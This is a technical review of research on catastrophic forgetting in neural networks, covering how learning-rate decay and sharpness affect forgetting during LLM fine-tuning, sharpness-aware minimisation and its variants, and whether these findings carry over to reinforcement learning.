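If a sharper base model forgets more, anything that raises sharpness during pretraining could cause overtraining. The edge of stability suggests that learning-rate decay raises sharpness, because a lower rate allows training to settle in a sharper region of the loss landscape.

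Hessian eigenvalues take too much computation to calculate for models this large, so Rofin and colleagues instead added a tiny amount of random noise to every weight and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. This measure reflects the average curvature rather than the largest eigenvalue. But in a model with 14 million weights, where they could compute the largest eigenvalue directly, it rose and fell together with the noise measure.

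Estimated sharpness grew during pretraining in all five models tested. In the two trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. This is the best evidence that the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the increase, because both models trained on a huge number of tokens at the constant rate without becoming noticeably sharper.

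The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout pretraining and fine-tuned each for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. At high rates, later checkpoints generally forgot more. In SmolLM3, forgetting and feature drift both suddenly increased at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

These observations come from models that other people trained, and developers often change the training data mixture during the decay too, so Rofin and colleagues ran a direct test. They took SmolLM3 from the constant-rate phase and trained it for another 2,000 steps, either at a constant rate or with a decay to zero over the last 1,000. Sharpness didn't rise in either run, and if anything it fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training data caused the result. Either is plausible, since 2,000 steps is very few compared with the 3.8 million before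 them, but the test weakens the case that decay alone caused the jump.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the link between decay and sharpness is correlational. Most of their models had between 1 and 3 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. They also compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples rather than by test performance on the new task. A low learning rate might therefore preserve old abilities and still produce a worse assistant, so the experiments don't show which rate gives the best tradeoff.

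### Pretraining without decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights on 350 and 500 billion tokens, using different learning-rate schedules. One version of each model kept a constant rate after the warm-up. The others used cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at zero or at 10% of the peak. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates.

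The table compares the model without decay to the best result from any schedule with decay, chosen separately for each column. The average after fine-tuning covers AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (a test of truthfulness) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge).

| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before | Average after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no decay | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 35.9 |
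| 1B, best with decay | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 | 36.7 |
| 8B, no decay | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 42.7 |
| 8B, best with decay | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 | 43.7 |

At both sizes, the base model pretrained with decay was better, but the one pretrained without decay had the higher average after fine-tuning. Its lead was 1.1 points at the larger size and only 0.3 points at the smaller size, and the 0.3-point lead could easily be noise. In a third comparison, with a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the lead was 0.7 points.

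However, these averages don't measure forgetting directly. AlpacaEval mostly tests the new skill. MMLU is closer to a test of old knowledge, and the models in the table that scored best on it were trained with decay.

Yano and colleagues came closer in a second set of experiments, which added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected high-quality data. They ran two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (reading comprehension), both before and after fine-tuning. The two 8-billion-weight models below differed only in their learning-rate schedule during mid-training. Both had a constant rate during pretraining, and they shared a fine-tuning rate.

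| Mid-training | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 52.8 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 36.4 |
| Decay to zero | 53.9 | 34.5 | 50.6 | 32.6 |

The model with decay lost 19 points in mathematics, while the one without decay lost nothing. In reading, the model with decay lost 18 points and the other lost 13. The mathematics prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning but only one after, so part of the drop in mathematics may come from the change of format.

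Mathematics also accounts for the whole advantage of the constant rate over decay in mid-training. Across all seven tests after fine-tuning, the constant-rate model averaged 44.7 and the decayed model 42.2. Without mathematics, the averages were 43.0 and 43.5. At 1 billion weights, the two models differed by less than two points in mathematics after fine-tuning. Decay may therefore make some abilities much more fragile without affecting others.

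The sharpness measurements fit the theory better. Yano and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and found that the 1-billion-weight models trained with decay ended about two to three times as sharp as the one trained without it. Sharper models tended to perform worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but with only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

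Some of the constant-rate models' improvement may have come from a delayed decay rather than from starting in a flatter place. Fine-tuning used a cosine schedule that ended at zero, so their learning rate did decay, but later and on the fine-tuning data. In the first set of experiments, the best fine-tuning rate for both constant-rate models was 0.0003, the same as their pretraining rate.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss and found less after a shorter decay, though only in small models. Together with the results from mid-training, this makes it likely that decay contributes to forgetting. But skipping decay clearly hurts a base model that nobody plans to fine-tune.

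### How low should the fine-tuning rate be?

People who fine-tune a released model can't change how its developers pretrained it, but they can choose their own learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations such as a patient's stroke-risk score. For each learning rate, they kept the checkpoint that scored highest on MedCalc and tested it on mathematics, coding and instruction following. The scores are percentages.

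| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

With the lower learning rate, the model scored 2.4 points lower on the new task but 31 points higher on general ability. The lower rate also preserved more general ability than any of the five methods for limiting forgetting that the researchers tried at the higher rate. Those methods included LoRA and averaging the old and new weights, and none kept the general score above 65%.

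Lin and colleagues support this with a bound on how much worse the model gets at predicting old data. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, it has the form

$$\text{loss on old data rises by at most } k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound never promises zero forgetting. They also find that the largest safe step is smaller when the training answers contain more tokens that the model considers unlikely. This would explain why a shopping task that required only a one-word label tolerated a rate of 0.000005, while the version with written reasoning did not.

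A low learning rate can also prevent the model from learning enough. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bar-exam questions, the best compromise raised its exam score by 23.3 points and lowered its score on older abilities by 9.9. Settings that kept this drop below 3 points raised the exam score by only 7.3.

They also found that most forgetting occurred on tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as coding or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores did not fall much. The Rofin experiments used only multiple-choice general tests, so their results may understate how much the models forgot.

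The advice has at least one clear exception. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples, and the lower of two learning rates caused more forgetting. After one pass through the data, the instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5% at 0.00001. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%. After one pass, the model trained at the lower rate had also learned less of the new task, so learning more doesn't explain its greater forgetting. Perhaps it had picked up the style of the reasoning examples before it could use that style well, but this is a guess.

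An abrupt change of data may also contribute to forgetting. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, and found that a smoother transition or replay of old data reduced the damage from overtraining. Since these methods were applied to the same checkpoints, sharpness can't alone determine how much fine-tuning harms a checkpoint.

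### Where the decay falls in the sequence

These results can be reconciled with the 2020 recipe, in which a falling rate reduces forgetting, because the two kinds of decay change different terms in the earlier bound. That bound is proportional to η₂²/η₁ when the old task ends at the edge of stability. The 2020 recipe reduces the bound by lowering η₂, whereas decay during pretraining raises it by lowering η₁. The invented rates below show the effect of a tenfold drop at different points.

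| Schedule | η₁, end of old task | η₂, new task | η₂²/η₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decay between tasks | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Decay within the old task, low rate afterwards | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Decay within the old task, high rate afterwards | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The 2020 recipe lowers the learning rate only between tasks, so the first task ends at a high rate and the next one takes smaller steps. When the rate decays at the end of pretraining, the old task ends at a low rate, and fine-tuning may then raise it again. In the table, the bound is a thousand times higher in this second case than with decay between tasks.

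Real differences are much smaller, because sharpness takes time to rise and may never reach the limit. Yano and colleagues measured a two- to threefold increase in sharpness, which would raise the bound by the same factor. You could cancel that by dividing the fine-tuning learning rate by only 1.4 to 1.7, provided the model still learned the new task.

In the 2020 recipe, later tasks end in sharper minima, but this does little harm while the learning rate keeps falling, because the steps shrink faster than the bound on sharpness grows. Returning to a high rate removes that protection. If someone trained on twenty tasks, starting at a rate of 0.1 and multiplying it by 0.8 after each task, and then returned to 0.1 for a twenty-first, the bound on forgetting the twentieth task would be over a hundred times higher than the bound on forgetting the first task was when the second began.

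## Does searching for flat minima directly reduce forgetting?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that searches for flat minima directly, usually reduces forgetting. In the most careful experiment, small language models pretrained with SAM forgot up to 80% less during fine-tuning than models pretrained with AdamW, although they started out no better and sometimes slightly worse. This supports the width hypothesis more strongly than the 2020 recipe does, because learning rate and dropout change many things besides sharpness. But SAM may also work in other ways, since it reduced forgetting in some networks whose measured sharpness didn't fall.

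### How SAM works

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021 to improve generalisation. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights, whereas SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

At a minimum w* with sharpness λ, the worst move of length ρ raises the loss by about ½λρ². SAM therefore searches for minima where L(w*) + ½λρ² is small. The second term is the earlier bound on forgetting for a displacement of length ρ. At the common setting of ρ = 0.05, a sharpness of 200 adds 0.25 to the objective and a sharpness of 20 adds 0.025, so the flatter minimum has the lower objective unless its ordinary loss is more than 0.225 higher.

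Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one uphill step along the gradient g. It then computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$$

Suppose a single weight w is at 0.01, with a loss of 100w² (a curvature of 200), a learning rate of 0.001 and ρ = 0.05. The gradient is 2, so plain gradient descent moves the weight to 0.008. SAM first climbs by ρ to 0.06, where the gradient is 12, and then moves the original weight by −0.012, past the minimum to −0.002. If training continues, the weight eventually alternates between about −0.0056 and 0.0056. With a curvature of 2, these jumps would be about a hundred times smaller. In a network with a valley of solutions, jumping from side to side tends to move the weights along the valley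 towards flatter ground.

SAM's radius of 0.05 may be too small. In the Rotated MNIST experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, the weights moved more than 150 times that distance between tasks at the more realistic learning rate. A minimum that is flat within 0.05 may not be flat over the larger distance, so experiments are needed to tell whether SAM reduces forgetting.

### SAM on sequences of tasks

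Mehta and colleagues used SAM on every task in several sequences. For the three image sequences, they trained a ResNet from either random or pretrained weights. Split CIFAR-50 has five tasks of ten categories each, and the "five datasets" sequence mixes handwritten digits, printed letters, clothing, house numbers and photographs. Each cell below gives final average accuracy (%), then forgetting (percentage points), averaged over five task orders.

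| Tasks | Starting weights | Ordinary training | SAM | Stable SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-50 | Random | 42.8 / 23.7 | 50.3 / 15.0 | 46.0 / 12.1 |
| Split CIFAR-50 | Pretrained | 86.3 / 7.1 | 90.5 / 4.2 | 84.1 / 5.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Random | 38.9 / 39.1 | 48.9 / 28.5 | 52.9 / 21.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 82.0 / 13.8 | 88.3 / 8.6 | 86.6 / 5.5 |
| Five datasets | Random | 33.7 / 51.5 | 47.6 / 40.6 | 50.2 / 40.3 |
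| Five datasets | Pretrained | 57.2 / 38.3 | 70.4 / 25.6 | 71.3 / 20.5 |

SAM reduced forgetting by 21% to 41%. Accuracy on each task just after training on it changed by between −1.1 and +3.0 points, so the reduction didn't come from the networks learning less in the first place.

The last column is also an independent check on the 2020 recipe. Stable SGD reduced forgetting in all six rows, by 22% to 60%, which confirms the direction of the original result but not its size. Forgetting was lower than with SAM in five rows, though only barely in one of them. But in five rows, Stable SGD's accuracy on new tasks was 3.6 to 8.3 points lower than with ordinary training, and SAM and Stable SGD each had the higher final accuracy in three rows. SAM was much easier to tune. Mehta and colleagues kept ρ at its default of 0.05 for all the image experiments, and they note that tuning Stable SGD could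 take 48 runs for a single dataset.

The gains were smaller on text. With a pretrained DistilBERT, SAM reduced forgetting from 16.7 to 13.9 points on five text-classification datasets and from 9.5 to 8.4 on Split YahooQA, where each task sorts questions into two topics. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across task orders. However, SAM reduced forgetting in all five pretrained language models tested, on both the five datasets and a harder sequence of 15, so the effect is probably real. On the harder sequence, models sometimes learned the tasks less well with SAM. For example, RoBERTa-base forgot 5.6 points less but learned the tasks 3.0 points less well.

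SAM also helps when combined with replay. On Split CIFAR-100, with a network trained from random weights, adding SAM to replay raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.5% and lowered forgetting from 29.8 to 20.9 points.

If wide minima protect old tasks, pushing a network into sharper minima should increase forgetting. Mehta and colleagues also tested Nudged-SGD, which takes smaller steps along the steepest directions and tends to end in sharper minima. Networks trained with it forgot more than ordinarily trained ones in all six comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 points. When training started from random weights, they also scored 3 to 5 points higher on new tasks just after learning them, so they had more performance to lose.

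These experiments used the same optimiser on old and new tasks. SAM could therefore have reduced forgetting by changing how the weights moved on later tasks, without widening the minima found on the old ones.

### C-Flat and the flatness-decomposition method

SAM can still prefer a sharp minimum if its loss is low enough. Continual Flatness (C-Flat), first published in 2024, adds a penalty on the steepest gradient nearby, so that it also favours neighbourhoods with gentle slopes. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *C-Flat++*, write the objective as

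$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)\;+\;c\,\rho\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\lVert\nabla L(w+\epsilon)\rVert$$

where c sets the strength of the added term. Near a parabolic minimum, the steepest gradient within distance ρ has length λρ, so the new term equals cλρ². Together with SAM's ½λρ², this gives the same penalty as SAM with a radius of ρ√(1 + 2c). C-Flat can therefore differ from a retuned SAM only where the loss isn't parabolic, or through the approximations each method makes.

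C-Flat also requires a lot of computation. Each step takes two forward and four backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for SGD and two of each for SAM. C-Flat++ applies the flatness search only when the gradient is large compared with a running estimate of sharpness. Li and colleagues report that it needs about 30% of C-Flat's computation on average and performs as well or better.

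Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared SAM and C-Flat with their own method, FLAD, in *Beyond Sharpness*. They added each optimiser to six existing continual-learning methods and tested it on tasks where the network had to tell all the categories apart without task labels. The table gives final average accuracy (%) on eight tasks from Tiny ImageNet, averaged over three runs.

| Method | SGD | SAM | C-Flat | FLAD |
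|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 19.1 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| iCaRL | 20.4 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| PODNet | 33.1 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| WA | 36.4 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 39.0 |
| FOSTER | 38.1 | 38.4 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| MEMO | 44.3 | 44.6 | 44.4 | 45.1 |

The average gain over SGD was 1.1 points for SAM, 0.9 for C-Flat and 2.0 for FLAD. C-Flat's extra computation did not improve on SAM here, as expected from the parabola, although its developers might have tuned it better. Across all 24 comparisons, which also covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SAM beat SGD in 20 and FLAD beat it in 22.

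FLAD splits the uphill step into two parts, one along the average gradient over many batches and one from noise specific to the current batch. It subtracts most of the first part and climbs along what remains. A full FLAD step takes as many forward and backward passes as a C-Flat step, but Chen and colleagues found that using FLAD for only 10% to 20% of epochs clearly improved on SGD.

Most of these gains are modest. They are also gains in average accuracy, so we can't tell from them how much came from reduced forgetting.

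### Pretraining language models with SAM

In a May 2026 study, Watts and colleagues pretrained language models with either SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned all of them with AdamW, so the optimiser used on the new task couldn't explain the difference in forgetting. This is close to the experiment needed to test the width hypothesis.

The models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and followed the design of OLMo. The researchers did over 80 pretraining runs, each on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They chose the learning rate that worked best for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gave AdamW an advantage. They then ran more than 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on five datasets: StarCoder (computer code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu 3 (instructions) and MusicPile (text about music). They varied the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.01 to plot a learning-forgetting frontier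 for each base model, and measured forgetting by the loss on web text.

At every model size, pretraining with SAM gave a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and loss on web text than pretraining with AdamW. The difference was clearest for the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder. At equal fine-tuning loss, its loss on web text rose by about 0.1 with SAM and about 0.5 with AdamW. The benefit was also large on MusicPile and smallest on Tülu 3, probably because Tülu 3 is more like the pretraining text.

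Before fine-tuning, the SAM models predicted web text about as well as the AdamW models or slightly worse. Watts and colleagues therefore tested whether the SAM models forgot less only because they trained more slowly and stopped before catastrophic overtraining set in. They compared 60-million-weight models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

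SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew as pretraining lengthened from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Among models trained on 800 tokens per weight, it was larger in those with 60 and 150 million weights than in the smallest ones. The SAM models also had the better frontier when fine-tuned with EWC, so a flatter starting point was useful even with a method designed to prevent forgetting.

### Higher peak rates and shorter decay

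Watts and colleagues also tested two ways of lowering sharpness without SAM. They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens at peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. A peak of 0.0003 gave the best base model, but the frontier on StarCoder kept improving as the peak rate rose. This happened with both cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules.

The second method was to shorten the final decay in the warmup-stable-decay schedule. A decay lasting 20% of training gave the best base model, but a decay of 5%, the shortest tested, gave the best frontier.

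Both results are consistent with the edge of stability. They also mean that developers who choose the learning rate with the lowest pretraining loss may get a model that forgets more. How much of the base model's quality to give up to reduce forgetting depends on how heavily someone will fine-tune it.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, which is a serious drawback for a large pretraining run. Since sharpness seems to rise mainly during the decay, Watts and colleagues tried AdamW for the first 90% of training and SAM for the last 10%. This kept much of SAM's benefit and added only about 10% to the computation.

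### SAM at a billion weights

They then applied the idea to OLMo-2-1B, a model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM while lowering the learning rate. The two resulting models scored almost the same on ten benchmarks, averaging 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM.

The researchers fine-tuned both models to the same loss on each new dataset and compared the drop in the benchmark average. The drop was smaller with SAM than with AdamW, by 31% after MetaMath (a set of mathematics problems), 22% after StackMathQA and 35% after Tülu 3. They measured both models' drops from a benchmark average of 43.2, which slightly favoured AdamW.

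Their account of MusicPile is inconsistent. In the results section, they write that SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but they give percentages only for the other three. In the conclusion, they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on MusicPile. The conclusion is more credible because it singles out this dataset as a failure and a question for future work, while the earlier sentence is a general summary. MusicPile should therefore count as no improvement, which is a little worrying because SAM's gain on MusicPile was among the largest in the small models.

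The result at this size also comes from one training run with each optimiser. Watts and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, which developers often use after fine-tuning.

The October 2026 experiments by Geetika and colleagues gave much weaker results. Adding SAM to SGD changed the loss on web text after fine-tuning by less than 0.01 for either model. With Muon, sharpness-aware variants helped on nanoGPT but not on Pythia-70M.

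The radius may explain part of this. On nanoGPT, the two Muon variants that reduced forgetting most, by 11% and 16%, used a radius of 0.01, but on Pythia-70M they used 0.0003. Geetika and colleagues chose each radius by the validation loss after a short run, which would favour a small radius if flatness reduces base quality somewhat. They also write that every run fine-tuned the same AdamW-pretrained model. If so, SAM could not have flattened the old minimum before fine-tuning, but the starting losses differ between runs, which suggests that they used SAM before fine-tuning too.

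One of their variants, SOMA, suggests that searching for flatness could take much less time. It reuses the gradient from the previous step to choose the uphill direction, and on nanoGPT it took only 3% longer than plain Muon, whereas the variants that computed a fresh gradient took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long. But SOMA reduced forgetting by only 4%.

### Did the minima become flatter where it mattered?

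SAM could lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue without flattening the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues therefore tested how well the second-order formula ½ΔᵀHΔ predicts forgetting, where Δ is the change in the weights during fine-tuning and H is the base model's Hessian. They fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on StarCoder and compared each model's predicted rise in loss on web text with the actual rise. The formula usually overestimated forgetting. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew as the rate rose. It was also more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and less accurate after longer pretraining.

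The estimate was therefore a rough upper limit on forgetting in practice, although nothing guarantees this in theory. Lowering the estimate should lower the maximum forgetting, but it won't necessarily reduce actual forgetting by the same amount, especially when the fine-tuning learning rate is high.

They then measured the curvature along the displacement, which they call directional sharpness:

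$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

In the earlier two-weight network with curvatures of 200 and 2, a displacement of (0.06, 0.08) has a directional sharpness of about 73. The largest eigenvalue is 200 whichever way the weights move, so directional sharpness is more relevant to forgetting.

At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, directional sharpness rose with longer pretraining, but it rose more slowly with SAM than with AdamW and was always lower. It fell with each increase in the peak pretraining learning rate. This answers one of the main criticisms of the original theory, that it relied on the steepest direction whether or not the new task moved the weights that way.

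Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM helps by flattening the base model along the fine-tuning path, not by shortening that path. The flattening is well supported, but a lower κ alone doesn't rule out a shorter path as well. The path also depends on the base model, so κ describes a base model together with its fine-tuning run.

Adding random noise to the weights avoids this difficulty because there is no second task. Watts and colleagues added noise with a norm between 0.9% and 2.5% of that of each layer's weights. The SAM models degraded less than the AdamW models, and the gap was largest after the longest pretraining. Because the size of the noise was fixed, smaller weight changes can't explain the result.

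They found the same with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes them all slightly. In the 60-million-weight models with the longest pretraining, it raised the loss two to three times as much after AdamW as after SAM.

In models with a billion weights, quantisation lowered the benchmark average from 43.2 to 38.9 for the model trained with AdamW, but only to 40.6 for the one trained with SAM. The researchers report this as 40% less damage. Most of the difference came from the school mathematics test, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Over the other nine tests, SAM reduced the damage by about 17%.

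### Can rescaling make sharpness meaningless?

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that a network's sharpness can change enormously while its outputs stay exactly the same. Their argument uses networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive number α multiplies the layer's output by α. Dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels this, so the network computes the same function as before:

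$$\frac{W_2}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

The curvature does change. A step of length d in the enlarged first layer has the same effect as a step of d/α before, so that layer's curvature is divided by α². The second layer shrinks by a factor of α, so its curvature is multiplied by α². You can make the largest eigenvalue as large as you like by choosing α.

The one-unit network from the discussion of dropout shows this. It has incoming weight w, outgoing weight v and loss (vw − 1)².

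| | w = 1, v = 1 | w = 0.1, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Sharpness | 4 | 200 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w | 0.01 | 1 |
| Loss after increasing both weights by 10% | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Two networks can give the same answers on every test example even though one is sharper, and in that case the sharper one can't generalise worse. This is a serious objection to using sharpness to explain generalisation.

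It is weaker as an objection to the account of forgetting, because two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. For the same error on a new example, a small step of plain SGD at the same learning rate changes the second network's output about 50 times as much as the first's, so the second network is more fragile under that kind of training. If later training instead changed every weight by the same percentage, the two networks would be equally fragile, and the difference in sharpness would be misleading.

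One response to the rescaling problem is to measure curvature along the displacement that training produces. If you rescale a network and its displacement together, ΔᵀHΔ stays the same, and so does the predicted forgetting. Directional sharpness only partly avoids the problem, because dividing by ‖Δ‖² makes the result depend on scale again. Comparing predicted with actual loss is safer in this respect than comparing κ between models.

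Another option is to adjust for the size of the weights. Geetika and colleagues mention ASAM, a variant of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's magnitude, so that rescaling layers no longer affects the measure of sharpness. In the table above, multiplying the curvature for w by w² gives 2 for both networks.

Watts and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their noise test by scaling the noise to each layer's weights. If pretraining with SAM had only moved scale from one layer to another, the test's results would not have changed. The objection therefore doesn't account for their finding, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that rely only on the largest eigenvalue.

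### SAM may help in other ways

Like Keskar and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss at nearby weights. The table gives the percentage rise in loss, averaged over tasks, and how much SAM reduced forgetting.

| Tasks | Starting weights | Sharpness, ordinary | Sharpness, SAM | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-50 | Random | 6.1 | 2.0 | 37% |
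| Five datasets | Random | 5.7 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Split CIFAR-50 | Pretrained | 0.4 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Five datasets | Pretrained | 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% |

When training started from random weights, SAM cut measured sharpness by about two-thirds. When it started from pretrained weights, measured sharpness was already low and rose slightly with SAM, yet forgetting fell at least as much as it did from random weights. The sharpness measure is crude, because it was based on only 100 random directions in a network with millions of weights and probably missed most of the steep ones.

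Chen and colleagues tested which part of the uphill step was useful in a relative of SAM that penalises steep gradients nearby. On ordinary image classification, using only the noise from each batch worked best, while climbing along the average gradient made the network less accurate. If the method worked by reducing the worst loss over the whole training set, you would expect the average gradient to be the better guide. Noise could still flatten minima by reducing curvature in many directions at once, and they did find lower eigenvalues with FLAD than with SGD or C-Flat, but SAM's objective doesn't describe that mechanism.

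SAM may also improve the features a network learns. Watts and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes part of SAM's generalisation benefit to better features, which come from more balanced learning. A base model with more useful features might need smaller changes to learn a new task, and so forget less even if its minimum were no flatter.

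## Does the recipe work for a reinforcement-learning agent?

In the most direct test so far, an agent that played a card game forgot far less with SGD than with Adam, but about two-thirds of the difference arose because the SGD agent had learned less in the first place. Batch size made almost no difference, and the researchers gave no separate scores for learning-rate decay or dropout. There are also theoretical reasons to expect the recipe to transfer poorly, because reinforcement learning violates several assumptions of the argument about forgetting.

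### What changes in reinforcement learning

A supervised network learns from fixed examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Many agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If it then receives reward r and reaches situation s′, training adjusts the weights to reduce

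$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2$$

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the target. The network supplies much of the target itself, which is called bootstrapping, so the target moves as the network learns.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent receives no immediate reward, and the network's estimate of the next situation's value is 10. The target for the current situation is 9, so an estimate of 9 has zero loss. If later training raises the next situation's estimated value to 12, the target becomes 10.8 and the loss (squared error) rises to 3.24, although the estimate for the current situation is still 9. Many agents slow these changes in the target by computing it with an older copy of the weights.

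The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. If it stops taking some action, it stops collecting examples of what that action leads to. Q-learning agents usually store recent experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so ordinary training mixes older and newer experience. But the buffer has a fixed size, and once experience from a new task has filled it, the agent is no better protected against forgetting the old task than a network in supervised training.

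### Which assumptions does this weaken?

The second-order argument compares the same loss function at two sets of weights. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) points out that in reinforcement learning the loss surface itself changes as the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) changes. Freezing a set of old experiences and their targets would give a fixed loss, but a bound on that loss would cover only those experiences, and the agent may now encounter situations they don't include.

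The argument also assumes that training on the first task ends near a minimum. In reinforcement learning, the targets and data keep changing, so training may never settle. Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the updates might not follow the gradient of any single function. If so, it isn't clear which function would have the wide minimum.

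Perhaps the most serious problem is that the loss can be a poor guide to how well the agent plays. Suppose the agent correctly values the best action at 5.0 and another at 4.9. Lowering the first estimate by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 makes the agent choose the worse action, but adds only 0.01 to each squared error. Raising both estimates by 3 instead would add 9 to each squared error without changing the agent's choice.

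Measurements of reward suggest that this is a real difficulty. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted the reward of trained policies as their weights moved along the policy gradient, the direction estimated to increase reward. In many environments, reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found extremely large fluctuations in reward from one training step to the next, while the loss changed smoothly. It trained agents to imitate demonstrations, which is supervised learning, so the problem comes from acting over many steps and not only from bootstrapping. A minimum could therefore be wide in the loss and still be close to a sharp drop in reward.

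*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) found that policy gradients tend to lie in directions where the loss curves steeply, which suggests a link between these cliffs and curvature. Curvature may therefore still matter for forgetting in reinforcement learning, even if a quadratic formula describes reward badly.

### Does the learning rate still control sharpness?

The recipe relies on a high learning rate to keep training out of sharp minima. Iordan and colleagues tested part of this by tracking sharpness, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, in agents playing simplified Atari games. They used gradient descent with and without momentum. For learning rate η and momentum β, the limit on sharpness is (2 + 2β)/η, or 2/η without momentum.

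When DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, was trained on fixed sets of recorded experience, sharpness rose to the limit and then hovered around it, as in supervised learning. When the agent learned from its own experience, sharpness grew early in training but levelled off below the limit. The results also depended on the loss. For C51, which predicts a whole distribution of future rewards, sharpness usually stayed below the limit on recorded experience but went far above it when the agent collected its own.

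An agent that generates its own data therefore doesn't reliably train at the edge of stability. If its sharpness is already below the limit, raising the learning rate may not produce a flatter solution. The experiments measured sharpness but not what the agents later forgot, and they didn't cover Adam.

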